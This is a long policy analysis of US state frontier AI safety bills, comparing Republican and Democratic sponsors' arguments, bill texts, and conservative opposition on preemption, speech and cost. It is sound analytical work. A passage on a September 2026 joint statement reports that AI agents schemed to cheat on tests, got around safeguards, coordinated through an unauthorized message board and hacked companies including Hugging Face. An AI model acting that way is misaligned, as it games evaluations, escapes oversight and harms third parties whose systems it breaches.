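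I think the Illinois vote is good evidence that most Republicans there will accept safety plans and audits when the largest developers accept them. It is much weaker evidence that any one of those Republicans would sponsor a bill requiring these measures, or defend it against their own party's leaders.

### New York and Connecticut

New York's legislature approved the RAISE Act in June 2025 and amendments to it in 2026. Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* reports the 2025 approval but gives no vote totals or names, so the table of supporters above has no row for New York.

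The two votes need separate counts, because counting both as support for frontier safety would mix the law's supporters with members who wanted to limit it. A Republican who voted yes in June 2025 supported a bill that would have barred the release of some models, which is further than California or Illinois has gone. A yes on the 2026 amendments could mean nearly the opposite. Governor Hochul had already signed the act by then, so a legislator who disliked frontier regulation had good reason to vote for amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

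A vote for Connecticut's SB 5 may not show support for frontier AI safety rules, because the bill is a broad AI package with only one frontier provision. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, notes that legislators took whistleblower protection for frontier developers' employees from the New York and California model but left out risk assessments, incident reports and audits. The state's new AI rules that year also covered companion chatbots and employers' use of AI, which affect far more people.

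A Republican might well have voted for Connecticut's package because it protected teenagers from chatbots, without noticing the whistleblower section. Only a separate vote on that section, or a speech about it, could show support for frontier safety. Even that support would be for a narrow protection that doesn't require any company to write a safety plan, so Connecticut's supporters don't belong in the same count as those in California and Illinois.

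### How common bipartisan sponsorship is

All three frontier laws have Democratic sponsors, but this does not show that the subject is unusually partisan, because few state AI laws of any kind have lead sponsors from both parties. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, gives the following shares.

| AI laws that states enacted | 2025 | 2026, to July 1 |
|---|---|---|
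| Sponsors from both parties, counting cosponsors | 32% | 31% |
| Primary sponsors from both parties | 11% | 7% |

States had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by July 1. About 34 of them had sponsors from both parties, but only about eight had primary sponsors from both.

Suppose frontier AI laws were as likely as other AI laws to have primary sponsors from both parties, which is a 7 to 11 percent chance for each law. There would then be a 70 to 80 percent chance that none of the three laws in California, New York and Illinois had them. The absence of a Republican lead sponsor was therefore likely, and it isn't a sign of special hostility to frontier safety. Three laws are also far too few to establish a difference.

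In 2026, companion chatbot laws or similar ones passed in six states where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers, and in eight where Republicans did. That year, 61 percent of Republican-controlled states enacted some kind of AI law, compared with 69 percent of Democratic-controlled states. Yet no Republican-controlled state has enacted a frontier AI safety law. Brennen's sponsorship figures can't explain this difference between frontier safety laws and other AI laws, because they cover only bills that became law and therefore exclude the bills by Lightner, Fiefia, Storer, Yager and Zachary.

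## How Republican and Democratic sponsors argued for similar bills

Republican and Democratic frontier bills share much of their text, and sponsors in both parties argued that AI companies should have to keep the safety promises they have already made. Their other arguments differed. In 2026, Democrats tended to talk about catastrophe and Republicans about children, but that description fits 2025 poorly.

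### The Democratic sponsors' case

Scott Wiener made the fullest Democratic case at two hearings of the California Assembly's privacy committee. At the first, on July 16, 2025, he said SB 53 was about catastrophic risks such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, major cybercrime and threats to critical infrastructure. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he treated these risks as a normal part of powerful technology, saying "Life is about risk." He wanted the state to understand the risks and then reduce them.

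Wiener aimed much of that statement at Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047. He said Newsom had acknowledged the risks, and that SB 53 followed the recommendations of Newsom's own expert group. The bill would require transparency and create no new liability for harm. Wiener also praised San Francisco's AI start-ups. He needed the signature of a governor worried about innovation, so he had reason to talk about innovation whatever his own priorities were.

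Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat who had not voted for SB 1047, told him the committee had not had enough time to digest the new text. He replied that "Congress is doing nothing, literally nothing," and that California therefore had more reason to act.

Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair, pressed Wiener harder on September 11, asking how legislators could know they would not stifle innovation. According to the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener answered that if the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, the public reaction could do far more damage to innovation. That argument works only if the bill makes an accident less likely, which is uncertain for a law that mostly requires disclosure. Dixon also doubted that criminals would care about the law. Wiener said developers can design models to be harder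 to misuse, and that the law would cover the large developers. Dixon voted yes minutes later, but her questions don't show why she supported the bill.

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores stressed how few companies his RAISE Act would reach, telling TechSpective (2025) that it applied only to "the absolute largest builders" and focused on catastrophic harms. Before introducing it, he had described it as a simplified bill "focused on the same problem" as SB 1047, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*. He and his Senate cosponsor, Andrew Gounardes, also used the industry's own warnings. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming significant, they replied that he was right and that "the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now" (New York State Senate (2025)).

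Bores also attacked corporate power when the governor signed the act. In New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), he said that technology should serve "people, not corporate power and profits" and that "a handful of AI giants" should not be in charge of the future. Doug Fiefia similarly complained that Google and its rivals cared more about money than humanity.

In 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, one of the Illinois sponsors, likened AI to the "Wild Wild West" and wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs," according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The Daily Herald reported that she also said lawmakers could not repeat their approach to social media. Supporters of the Utah and Nebraska bills drew the same lesson.

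Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said, "The states shouldn't be doing this," according to the law firm Akerman. He thought a federal approach would be best, but Congress had not taken up the issue. Senator Bill Cunningham, who led the Illinois Senate's AI package, wanted to fill that gap with a de facto national standard. He said California, New York and Illinois together cover about 40 percent of the country's AI market (Schweikert 2026, *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*).

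Fiefia defended state authority as a principle worth upholding even against a president of his own party, while the Democrats mostly treated state law as a second-best substitute for federal law.

### The joint statement of September 2026

By September 2026 the Democratic sponsors wanted more than disclosure. On September 3, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) responded to reports that AI agents had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, calling this "a warning shot to us all." Wiener, Didech and Edly-Allen also signed the statement.

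The reports concerned OpenAI. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, says the agents got around safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was also unveiling GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company rates as critical.

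The five sponsors asked every frontier developer to join a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate its terms together, and third parties could verify that they kept to them. The framework would slow the development of more capable systems until safety research had clearly overtaken it. The sponsors thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, because AI was advancing faster than governments could act. They still wanted state, federal and international rules.

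None of the sponsors' three laws limits how fast a company may develop AI, so their request went beyond what they had legislated. It also relied on a voluntary agreement, although they had argued for legislation on the grounds that voluntary promises are not enough. Outside verification would partly address that problem, but the statement sets no pace, names no verifier and gives no penalty for leaving the agreement. It also doesn't address antitrust law, which could make competitors wary of agreeing to slow down together.

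The signers were the lead sponsors of the enacted laws, who are all Democrats, so the lack of Republican signatures is weak evidence about Republican opinion. The statement is better evidence of what Democrats emphasized. It doesn't mention children, even though teenage suicides linked to chatbots were widely known by then.

### Findings, opening statements and press releases compared

Comparing the same kind of document from each party is fairer than comparing a Republican's testimony with a Democrat's press release, because readers could mistake differences in format for differences between the parties.

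California's SB 53 and Tanya Storer's LB 1083 in Nebraska allow two such comparisons. Both bills begin with findings, which state the legislature's reasons, and full transcripts of both sponsors' opening statements are available. SB 53 is less suitable for comparing press releases, because Wiener introduced it months before he added the safety plans. The table instead uses Gounardes's release on the RAISE Act and Fiefia's on HB 286, although Gounardes issued his when his bill passed the Senate and Fiefia issued his when he introduced his bill.

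A theme is "major" here if it has a finding to itself or at least three sentences, and "minor" if it has less.

| Theme | SB 53 findings (D) | LB 1083 findings (R) | Wiener's opening, July 2025 (D) | Storer's opening, February 2026 (R) | Gounardes's release, June 2025 (D) | Fiefia's release, January 2026 (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Major | Major | Major | Major | Major | Major, without examples |
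| Children | None | Major | None | Major | Minor | Major |
| Companies' honesty about risk | Major | Major | Major | Major | Major | Major |
| State authority | None | Minor | Minor | Major | None | None |
| Innovation and AI's benefits | Major | Major | Major | Major | Major | Minor |
| China | None | None | None | Minor | Minor | None |

The parties differ more clearly in their attention to children than in their attention to catastrophic harm. California's SB 53, the Democratic bill, has 16 findings, of which three name catastrophic risk and none mentions children, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Nebraska's LB 1083, the Republican bill, has four findings in the text printed by the Nebraska Legislature, covering AI's benefits, catastrophic risk, risks to minors, and transparency. Catastrophic risk therefore takes up a larger share of the Republican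 bill's findings. Nebraska's last finding closely follows California's.

Storer's and Wiener's opening statements are each roughly a thousand words long. In the hearing transcript, Nebraska Legislature's *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee* (2026), Storer says "child" or "children" ten times and "catastrophic" twice. Wiener said "catastrophic" once in his July opening and did not mention children. Word counts are a crude measure and don't show the order of Storer's points. She began with the deaths of two teenagers, in Florida and California, and described their earlier conversations with chatbots. She then turned to AI systems that gave instructions for making weapons, Chinese use of American AI for cyberattacks, and warnings from inside the industry.

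Storer told the committee that child safety and public safety were "not separate problems," because the models that could cause a catastrophe also power the chatbots children use. This is a good reason to ask one company to report on both, but a weaker reason to think the same precautions will work, since stopping a model from helping to make a pathogen is a different task from getting it to respond well to a suicidal teenager. Her bill also covered chatbot companies that use smaller models, and her argument doesn't apply to them.

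Her written summary, *Introducer's Statement of Intent* (Storer, 2026), instead refers to "potential risks to public safety and children," in that order, and does not describe any suicides. She may have led with the two deaths in person because she thought they would move the committee, which had heard her speak about children and social media a year earlier.

The contrast between the sponsors is clearest in their press releases. Gounardes (2025) opens *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* by asking whether you would let your child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags, but he mentions the child only as an analogy. The harms he then lists are biological weapons, automated crime and loss of control. Fiefia's release, published by Utah Policy, mentions children in its headline and refers to "severe" risks without naming a weapon or a cyberattack. He told the Deseret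 News that both of his AI bills that session came from a concern that AI was already shaping children's lives.

Storer and Gounardes both described China as a place where people misuse American models, for hacking in her case and for surveillance in his. Neither mentioned a race with China. At the Nebraska hearing, Bebe Strnad of the attorney general's office did speak of a race. She called winning it critically important to American security, but said that "our kids cannot be the collateral damage."

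### Shared arguments and shared advisers

All six documents call for companies to be open about risk, and the sponsors defended this with similar arguments. California's findings credit the major developers with publishing safety plans voluntarily but call the reporting inconsistent. Gounardes and Fiefia both pointed out that companies had promised to write such plans and that no law required them to. Storer said her bill only asked companies to "tell the public what they're already doing."

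A company would find this argument hard to reject, because it would have to explain why it does not want to be held to its own policy. But a company that expects the state to enforce its promises may make fewer of them. None of the sponsors addressed this problem in these documents.

The same organizations advised sponsors in both parties, so the similarity is weaker evidence that the parties agree. The Secure AI Project, which backed SB 53, also helped shape Fiefia's bill, according to TechBuzz News. Its analyst Andrew Doris told the Nebraska committee that he had worked with Storer and her cosponsor to develop LB 1083. Fiefia's release quotes Doris and a vice president of Encode, which also backed SB 53, but not Fiefia himself.

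In Nebraska, Doris repeated, word for word, a warning about controlling AI that he had given in Michigan. But he began with chatbots and young people, saying that "you don't need an AI guy" to explain why those cases were awful. He then discussed hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

The polls that both Republicans cited also combined the two subjects. According to Fiefia's release, 90 percent of Utah voters supported requiring protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children." Storer cited 85 percent support in Nebraska for a similar requirement. A voter who cared about only one of those aims would probably still have said yes, so the polls can't show whether either bill's frontier AI provisions were popular.

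### The bills of 2026 that joined the two harms

Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* reports that at least four states had bills in 2026 that addressed both catastrophic risk and harm to minors. Republicans sponsored the bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, and Democrats sponsored the Illinois bill in both chambers.

Fiefia told his committee that the child protection plan was the part of his bill that other states did not require, Cabrera reported. Illinois Democrats were not committed to combining child protection with catastrophic risk. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, describes an April hearing at which Edly-Allen presented SB 3261, which combined the two, and SB 3312, which dealt only with catastrophic risk. Her third bill would have required an adult's permission for minors to use some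 AI features. Illinois eventually adopted SB 315, which covers only catastrophic risk. Senator Laura Ellman's SB 316, in the same package, dealt with chatbots and suicidal teenagers.

Didech's combined bill in the Illinois House and Storer's in Nebraska have mostly the same structure, so the differences between them may reflect what each sponsor or drafter cared about.

| | Didech's bill in Illinois (D) | Storer's bill in Nebraska (R) |
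|---|---|---|
| Findings that mention minors | None of 13 | One of four |
| Standard for the plan on catastrophic risk | Must prevent unreasonable risk if the company carries it out | Company sets its own |
| Using or releasing a model that poses unreasonable catastrophic risk | Banned | No ban |
| Whose chatbots can pose a child safety risk | Frontier developers' only | Any large provider's |
| Child safety incidents a company must report | Death or bodily injury | Death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress |

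The Democrat's bill had stricter rules on catastrophic risk, while the Republican's had stricter rules on chatbots. These differences are better evidence of the sponsors' priorities than their speeches are, because they would have changed what companies had to do. The findings in Didech's bill largely copy California's, which also suggests that someone added the child-safety half to an existing frontier bill without revising the bill's stated reasons.

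The pattern is only partly partisan. Fiefia's bill, like Didech's, covered child safety risk only from frontier developers' own chatbots. Drafters also copy from one another's bills, so a clause may reflect the text they started from as much as the sponsor's wishes.

### Party, timing and the executive order

Three explanations could account for the Republicans' greater emphasis on children. Republican sponsors may care more about the subject, or depend more on groups that do. The difference may instead be one of timing, since sponsors of either party who wrote bills in 2026 may have been responding to teenage suicides that were not yet widely known in early 2025. Or Republicans may have wanted to use the child-safety exception in Trump's executive order of December 2025. Sorting the bills by date and party helps distinguish among these explanations.

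| Sponsors | Introduced by September 2025 | Introduced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act: catastrophe only | SB 3312 and SB 315: catastrophe only. SB 3261 and Didech's bill: both harms |
| Republicans | Sarah Lightner's HB 4668: catastrophe only | HB 286, LB 1083 and the Tennessee bill: both harms |

Party alone does not explain the first column. Lightner's Michigan bill addressed mass harm and had no child protection plan. In 2024 Devon Mathis, the California Republican who spoke for SB 1047, talked about power grids and water systems.

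Timing explains more. In August 2025 Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over their son's death. Two weeks later, Dixon asked Wiener for the worst scenario. Wiener listed weapons and attacks on banks and the electric grid, then added that models had tried to get children to commit suicide. He admitted that this "may or may not fall into the definitions" in SB 53, which does not cover it. Nobody had asked him about children, so he apparently thought the subject would help his case. A few months later, Illinois Democrats wrote child safety into a frontier bill.

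The Illinois Senate Democrats did not keep this emphasis. Their releases on SB 315's committee vote in May and its signing in July don't mention children. This may be because a colleague had a bill about teenagers in the same package, so Edly-Allen had less need to talk about them.

The executive order affected how Storer argued, since she cited its child-safety exception to her committee. But she cited it to answer a possible objection, which doesn't show that the exception was her reason for including minors in the bill. Fiefia had called the order overreach. Illinois Democrats also wrote a combined bill, and Cunningham said they would "do the right thing regardless" of the administration's threats. A legislator could therefore combine the two subjects without wanting the order's protection.

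Timing best explains why both parties introduced combined bills, but it doesn't explain why only Democrats introduced bills limited to catastrophe in 2026. The groups each side relied on may better explain that difference. Marion Miner of the Nebraska Catholic Conference told Storer's committee that both halves of her bill were important, but that his organization had come "primarily for the child protection component." A Republican who dropped that half might have lost such allies. The order probably also made child safety more attractive to Republicans. How much it added is unknown, because Republicans introduced all three of their 2026 bills in January, after both the Raine lawsuit and the order.

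Three Republican bills are also too few to show which explanation is right. If every sponsor in 2026, of either party, had been equally likely to write a combined bill or one limited to catastrophe, there would still have been a one in eight chance that all three Republican bills were combined. That calculation treats the bills as independent, but the Secure AI Project worked on at least two of them.

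Some comparisons could still narrow the possibilities:

- **Early drafts.** If a draft of HB 286 or LB 1083 from before December 11, 2025 already had duties about minors, the order was not their source.
- **Democrats in Republican-controlled states.** They face the same federal threats as their Republican colleagues but answer to different voters. If they also lead with children, the order or the local legislature matters more than party.
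- **Republicans in Democratic-controlled states.** Senator Sue Rezin of Illinois sponsored a chatbot bill in 2026 and said its ultimate goal was to protect kids. Hers was not a frontier bill, so it doesn't show how she would argue for one.
- **The same sponsor in a later year.** Fiefia has said he will refine HB 286 for another session. If Congress preempted state frontier rules but spared child-safety laws, the reward for stressing children would grow. If it left states free to regulate both, the reward would mostly disappear, and his choice of argument would say more about his own priorities.

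## The case other Republicans and conservatives made against the bills

Conservative opponents of the frontier bills mostly argued about who should regulate AI and what the rules would cost, and said little about whether a model could kill fifty people. They made their fullest case in the spring of 2026. On March 20 the administration sent Congress its recommendations in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two groups also wrote to Tennessee legislators to oppose the bill by Ken Yager and Jason Zachary. One was NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, and the other was the Council for Citizens Against Government Waste (CCAGW), which campaigns against wasteful public spending. Put together, their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

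1. Companies develop AI in one state and sell it in all of them, so its development is interstate commerce.
2. AI development affects national security and foreign policy, which are federal subjects.
3. State rules that differ from one another burden American companies and help China.
4. A duty to publish a safety plan compels a company to speak, which the First Amendment restricts.
5. Congress should therefore set one light national standard, and states should not regulate AI development.

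These premises do more to show that Congress may act than that states should do nothing until it does.

### Interstate commerce and national security

The White House wrote that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" because that development inherently crosses state lines and affects national security and foreign relations. States would keep their zoning powers over data centers, rules for their own use of AI, and general laws against fraud and harm to children or consumers.

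There is a good case for this position. Doug Fiefia's Utah bill would have bound companies whose employees and customers mostly live elsewhere and can't vote against a Utah legislator. Federal agencies also have secret information about weapons and foreign hackers that state offices lack. A state official who received a report on a model's capabilities involving pathogens might not know what to do with it.

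But Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, a legal critique of the framework, points out that AI's interstate reach allows Congress to regulate it but does not by itself bar states from doing so. States often regulate products from elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from farms that keep breeding pigs in small pens, though most of those farms are in other states. Congress can override such laws, and MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) concludes that only Congress can fully stop the growth of state AI laws.

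In Deseret News (2026), a defender of Fiefia's bill used national security to argue the opposite. The defender cited the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's Claude against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro as a sign that bad actors could also do great damage with AI, and said Utah had "every right to be prepared."

The White House proposed little to replace the state rules. It asked Congress to make sure national security agencies can understand frontier models and plan for their dangers, partly by consulting developers. It did not recommend that companies publish safety plans or report incidents, and it advised against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* notes that the White House framework does not address AI's most catastrophic risks.

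The administration could reply that light regulation is a deliberate policy, and that a state defeats it by adding its own duties. That view is coherent, but it is an objection to the duties themselves, whichever government imposes them, so a conservative who thinks someone should require safety plans has no reason to accept it.

The White House's preemption test is also one-sided. It would have Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." Courts use a similar phrase when they weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. As Just Security explains, the White House's version has no step for weighing the benefits, so a safety law's value in preventing a disaster might not count.

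### Costs, China and lawsuits

The Trump administration warned in *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (White House, 2026) that conflicting state laws would weaken the country's "ability to lead in the global AI race." NetChoice (2026) applied this argument to Tennessee in testimony on April 6, objecting that companies would have to report safety incidents to a state attorney general instead of through one federal channel. It said the administration believed such discord would hand American leadership to foreign adversaries.

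No federal law had created that channel, and the bill would have let officials accept a comparable federal reporting standard if Congress passed one, according to StateScoop. The link to China is also weak, because the bill's frontier duties closely followed those the same companies already had in California.

NetChoice argued that small firms would suffer most. It gave the example of a Nashville start-up building AI tools for hospitals, with a dozen employees and $3 million in funding, and said the company would have to hire auditors and write catastrophic risk assessments. The bill's revenue thresholds would have exempted such a company. NetChoice's second example was a tutoring company with 40 employees. The bill would have covered it only if it had $25 million in revenue and a million monthly users, and NetChoice gave neither figure.

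Its example of a Knoxville accountant is better. The accountant would have no duties under the bill but might lose a useful product if a large provider turned off features in Tennessee to avoid the rules. This could happen under any state regulation of a large supplier. It seems unlikely under the frontier duties, since a company that had already written a safety plan for California would save little by leaving Tennessee.

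In an April 13 letter to the Tennessee House, CCAGW's president called the bill's paperwork vague and predicted that many AI companies would abandon the state, much as the Mackinac Center had predicted for Michigan (Schatz, 2026). He also objected to fines for failing to publish "an approved safety plan," although the bill did not require anyone to approve the plans. More broadly, he argued that only the federal government should regulate AI services because companies sell them across state lines. By that reasoning, a state could not apply its fraud laws to a chatbot sold nationally, yet the White House wanted states to keep those laws.

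NetChoice's most original objection was that a published child safety plan would give plaintiffs "a ready-made standard of care," as Bos (2026) wrote to a Tennessee Senate committee on March 23 in *Letter of Opposition*. If a company promised that a person would review any conversation about self-harm within an hour, but the review took a day and the teenager died, the parents' lawyer could quote that promise in court. The bill gave users no new right to sue, but it would have made existing kinds of lawsuits easier to win. Supporters might welcome that, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less, which would weaken a law that depends on their promises.

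Bos also argued that the White House's child safety exception covered only general laws, such as bans on sexual abuse material, and not rules written for chatbots. The framework's wording allows that reading, but the rewrite the White House suggested two weeks after her letter kept the bill's child safety plan.

Both groups advised Tennessee to leave the matter to Washington. By June, Congress had stalled, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Members of both parties had criticized a new House draft, described in GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). MultiState reported that the Commerce Department had also missed its deadline for listing "onerous" state laws. Bos had cited that deadline as a reason for Tennessee to worry.

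### Who the opponents represent

NetChoice represents the internet industry, so it has a direct interest in the outcome. It also sues states often, and its *About Us* page lists cases against Maryland, Florida, Texas and others, including one against Tennessee over sales tax. Legislators therefore had reason to take its talk of a court challenge seriously.

CCAGW's interest is harder to identify. Its *Financial Information* shows that the council and its sister organization received 92 percent of their 2023 income from foundations and corporations and 8 percent from individuals, but does not name the donors, so AI companies may or may not be among them.

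Free-market groups and technology companies often support the same federal proposals. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes Americans for Prosperity, Americans for Tax Reform and the Abundance Institute, along with Meta, Microsoft and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Abundance Institute and TechNet, another group on the list, had both testified against Fiefia's bill. This shows an alliance, but not that the companies paid for the free-market groups' opinions. Several of those groups would probably oppose new regulation anyway.

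### The free speech objection

Bos based the First Amendment argument on *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court sided with anti-abortion pregnancy centers that objected to posting notices California had written. She argued that courts have since scrutinized more closely any required disclosure that goes beyond uncontroversial facts. In her view, a company makes a statement of judgment when its safety plan explains how it "defines and assesses thresholds" for catastrophic risk.

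The argument is strongest against the plan and weaker against incident reports and test results, which are mostly facts. The pregnancy centers had to display the state's message, whereas a developer would describe its own policy in its own words. A court could reasonably rule either way on the plan. If a court had struck down the publication rules in Utah's bill, a severability clause would have kept the rest in force, including the reports to the state.

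The First Amendment also binds Congress, so a federal law requiring companies to publish their safety plans would face the same challenge as a state law. The free speech argument therefore applies to mandatory publication in general and is not a reason to prefer federal rules to state ones.

### Haskins and Cox

Justin Haskins, a vice president of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, defended Fiefia's bill in the Washington Examiner article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026). The article appeared on March 4, a day after the Utah House moved the bill off its calendar. Haskins agreed with the White House that clumsy regulation is dangerous and that conservatives should distrust European and "deep-blue" AI rules. But he thought conservatives should also want powerful institutions to be open about products that can cause real harm, and he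 warned them not to confuse limited government with "no rules for the biggest players."

His case depends partly on an analogy with social media. He argued that private companies had already throttled speech and that AI models would give them more control over what people read. He added that these companies do not operate in a free market, because the law limits their liability. The argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that less regulation always means more freedom, but it supports the bill only indirectly, because the public would not learn how a chatbot selects news from a plan to prevent biological attacks.

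Haskins also invoked the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. He noted that states have long handled consumer protection, child safety and fraud. This argument is strong against the White House memo opposing the Utah bill, since a memo cannot take away a state's power to legislate, but weak against preemption by Congress, which can override state law when it regulates interstate commerce.

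He also feared that companies would adopt European or Chinese rules everywhere, because they prefer following one strict standard. A Utah law would not free them from those rules. If strict rules spread this way, California's can spread to Utah, as many conservative opponents of state regulation fear.

Governor Spencer Cox of Utah defended state authority at a Politico event in Washington on February 19, a week after the memo. KUER quotes him as saying "regulation should be left to the states." But his best-known remark that day made a distinction similar to the administration's. He said it was "one thing" if "we're fighting China and you're developing your model," but he would get involved "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state." He predicted that the Supreme Court would back him.

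That remark supports the child protection half of Fiefia's bill better than the half about catastrophic risk. Cox had earlier warned, in *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence* (Cox and Busse, 2025), that premature regulation can choke off innovation. But he also told the February audience that government should regulate AI companies "to make sure they don't destroy humankind," according to Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (2026). Taken literally, that would include catastrophic risk, but he did not say how a state could address it without affecting development.

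### Whether a duty to publish regulates development

Fiefia told his committee that his bill "doesn't touch development," but Bos called the similar duties in Tennessee "squarely AI development regulation." Kirk Cullimore, the Utah Senate's majority leader, also worried that Fiefia's bill would regulate development, and told KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026) that Utah had always wanted "a super light touch" there.

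One clause of the Utah bill shows why they could disagree. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, a large frontier developer would have had to publish summaries of:

- the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its own safety plan;
- the results;
- how far outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took to carry out the plan for that model.

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March. Its plan calls for testing whether the model helps a novice make a pathogen. The test shows that it helps a little, so the company adds a filter, tests again, posts a summary on its website and releases the model the next day.

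Fiefia reads the clause as requiring the company to be honest about what it sells. The clause applies only when the company offers the model to others. It does not specify a test or a passing score, and nobody in Utah has to approve the result. The company could have skipped the filter, published the worrying result and released the model anyway, if its plan allowed that. Securities law similarly requires a company selling shares to disclose the risks but still lets it sell a risky investment.

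Bos reads the clause as affecting the work before the sale. A company cannot summarize assessments it has not made, and another section of the bill requires it to "write, implement, comply with" a plan that describes its assessments in detail. Together, the two sections require some testing, which engineers have to schedule, and the release has to wait for the summary.

An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) took the argument further with a hypothetical developer whose model could help children but might be misused by some users. After the company publishes the risks, activists attack it, and it slows or stops some of its work to protect its reputation. The example concerns child safety, but the same could happen with catastrophic risk. This is a real drawback, especially if the publicity is unfair. But if this effect means a law regulates development, almost every disclosure law regulates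 production. For example, a restaurant that has to print calorie counts may change its recipes.

The clause alone fits Fiefia's description better. His bill's duties on unreleased and internally used models do not fit that description, because a company could be subject to these duties without selling anything in Utah. The duties regulate development, although they mostly let the company write its own rules.

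Tennessee's bill was closer to California's SB 53, which the state's governor signed, than to SB 1047, which he vetoed. SB 1047 went much further. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it would have required a safety protocol before training began and the ability to shut a model down, and would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk. NetChoice told Tennessee that its bill had requirements similar to those in SB 1047 and cited the veto as a warning.

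NetChoice's two main objections are also in tension. If the bill only makes companies describe what they do, the free speech argument is stronger and the claim that it regulates development is weaker. The reverse is true if the bill changes how companies build models. Both objections can still succeed against different sections.

The distinction will matter in court if Congress adopts the White House's wording. Just Security asks how a judge would classify a law that requires developers to report safety testing but does not require the testing. Utah's clause resembles that example, and the framework does not specify how to classify such a law.

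### How much of a patchwork the bills would create

R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* calls state AI laws "confusing, contradictory, and costly." State AI laws as a whole clearly vary. Bos cited Colorado's rules for high-risk systems, Texas's bans on certain uses and California's transparency laws. She said that many state regimes directly conflict, but gave no example of a company that could not obey two of them at once.

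The frontier bills differ much less, because their drafters worked from similar texts. The subjects that Mayer Brown (2025) lists for a California safety plan match Utah's almost item by item. The remaining differences matter most if they force a company to do different things in different states.

| Subject | How the texts differ | Could one practice satisfy them all? |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the safety plan | Nearly the same in California and Utah's bill | Yes, one plan |
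| When to publish risk summaries | California: before or at release. Utah's bill: before release | Yes, publish earlier |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days in California and Utah's bill; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Yes, report within 72 hours, but to several offices |
| Independent audit | Required in Illinois only | Yes, an audit that meets Illinois's rules |
| Models posing unreasonable catastrophic risk | Didech's Illinois bill: no use or release. California and Utah's bill: no ban | Only by not using or releasing the model |

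A company can handle most of these differences by following the strictest rule everywhere, though that adds work. The exception is the ban in Didech's bill, which Illinois did not enact. It would have replaced the company's judgment about acceptable risk with the state's. If several states passed such bans and their courts disagreed about what is unreasonable, a company could face conflicting requirements for the same model.

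Utah's Republican bill was also lighter than California's law in some ways. California requires a basic transparency report from frontier developers of every size, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, while Utah's bill would have required reports on new models only from large frontier developers.

Companies can still face problems when states copy each other's laws. Attorneys general and courts in different states can interpret the same words differently, for example when deciding whether a company has "substantially modified" a model. If twenty states had identical laws with a $1 million maximum fine for a first violation, one misleading sentence on a company's website could also bring up to $20 million in fines. The Utah bill would have let the state's AI office set up alternative procedures for incident reporting once equivalent or stricter federal rules existed,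 but it made no similar provision for a company that had already reported to California.

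## Why the Republican sponsors acted

A Republican who sponsored a frontier AI safety bill in 2026 had to oppose the White House and much of the free-market right. Some sponsors may have acted out of conviction or personal experience, and others because voters and family groups wanted a bill. Lobbying may also have played a part. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reported in April that two advocacy groups had lobbied for the bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee.

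More than one of these explanations can be true, and they may explain different parts of the same bill. A senator's worry about teenagers and chatbots could explain why her bill requires a child protection plan, but not why it also makes companies report the theft of model weights.

### The sponsors' earlier records

Doug Fiefia had a record on technology before the known lobbying began. In 2025, his first year in the Utah House, he sponsored the Digital Choice Act, which lets people take their data with them when they change social media services. KSL dates the governor's ceremonial signing to April 4, six months before the earliest known lobbying registration by either group in Utah. The act doesn't address weapons or cyberattacks, but it shows that Fiefia was already willing to regulate large technology companies.

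He worked at Google even earlier. His account of what he learned there is weaker evidence than the act, because he gave it in interviews after he had made AI his main issue.

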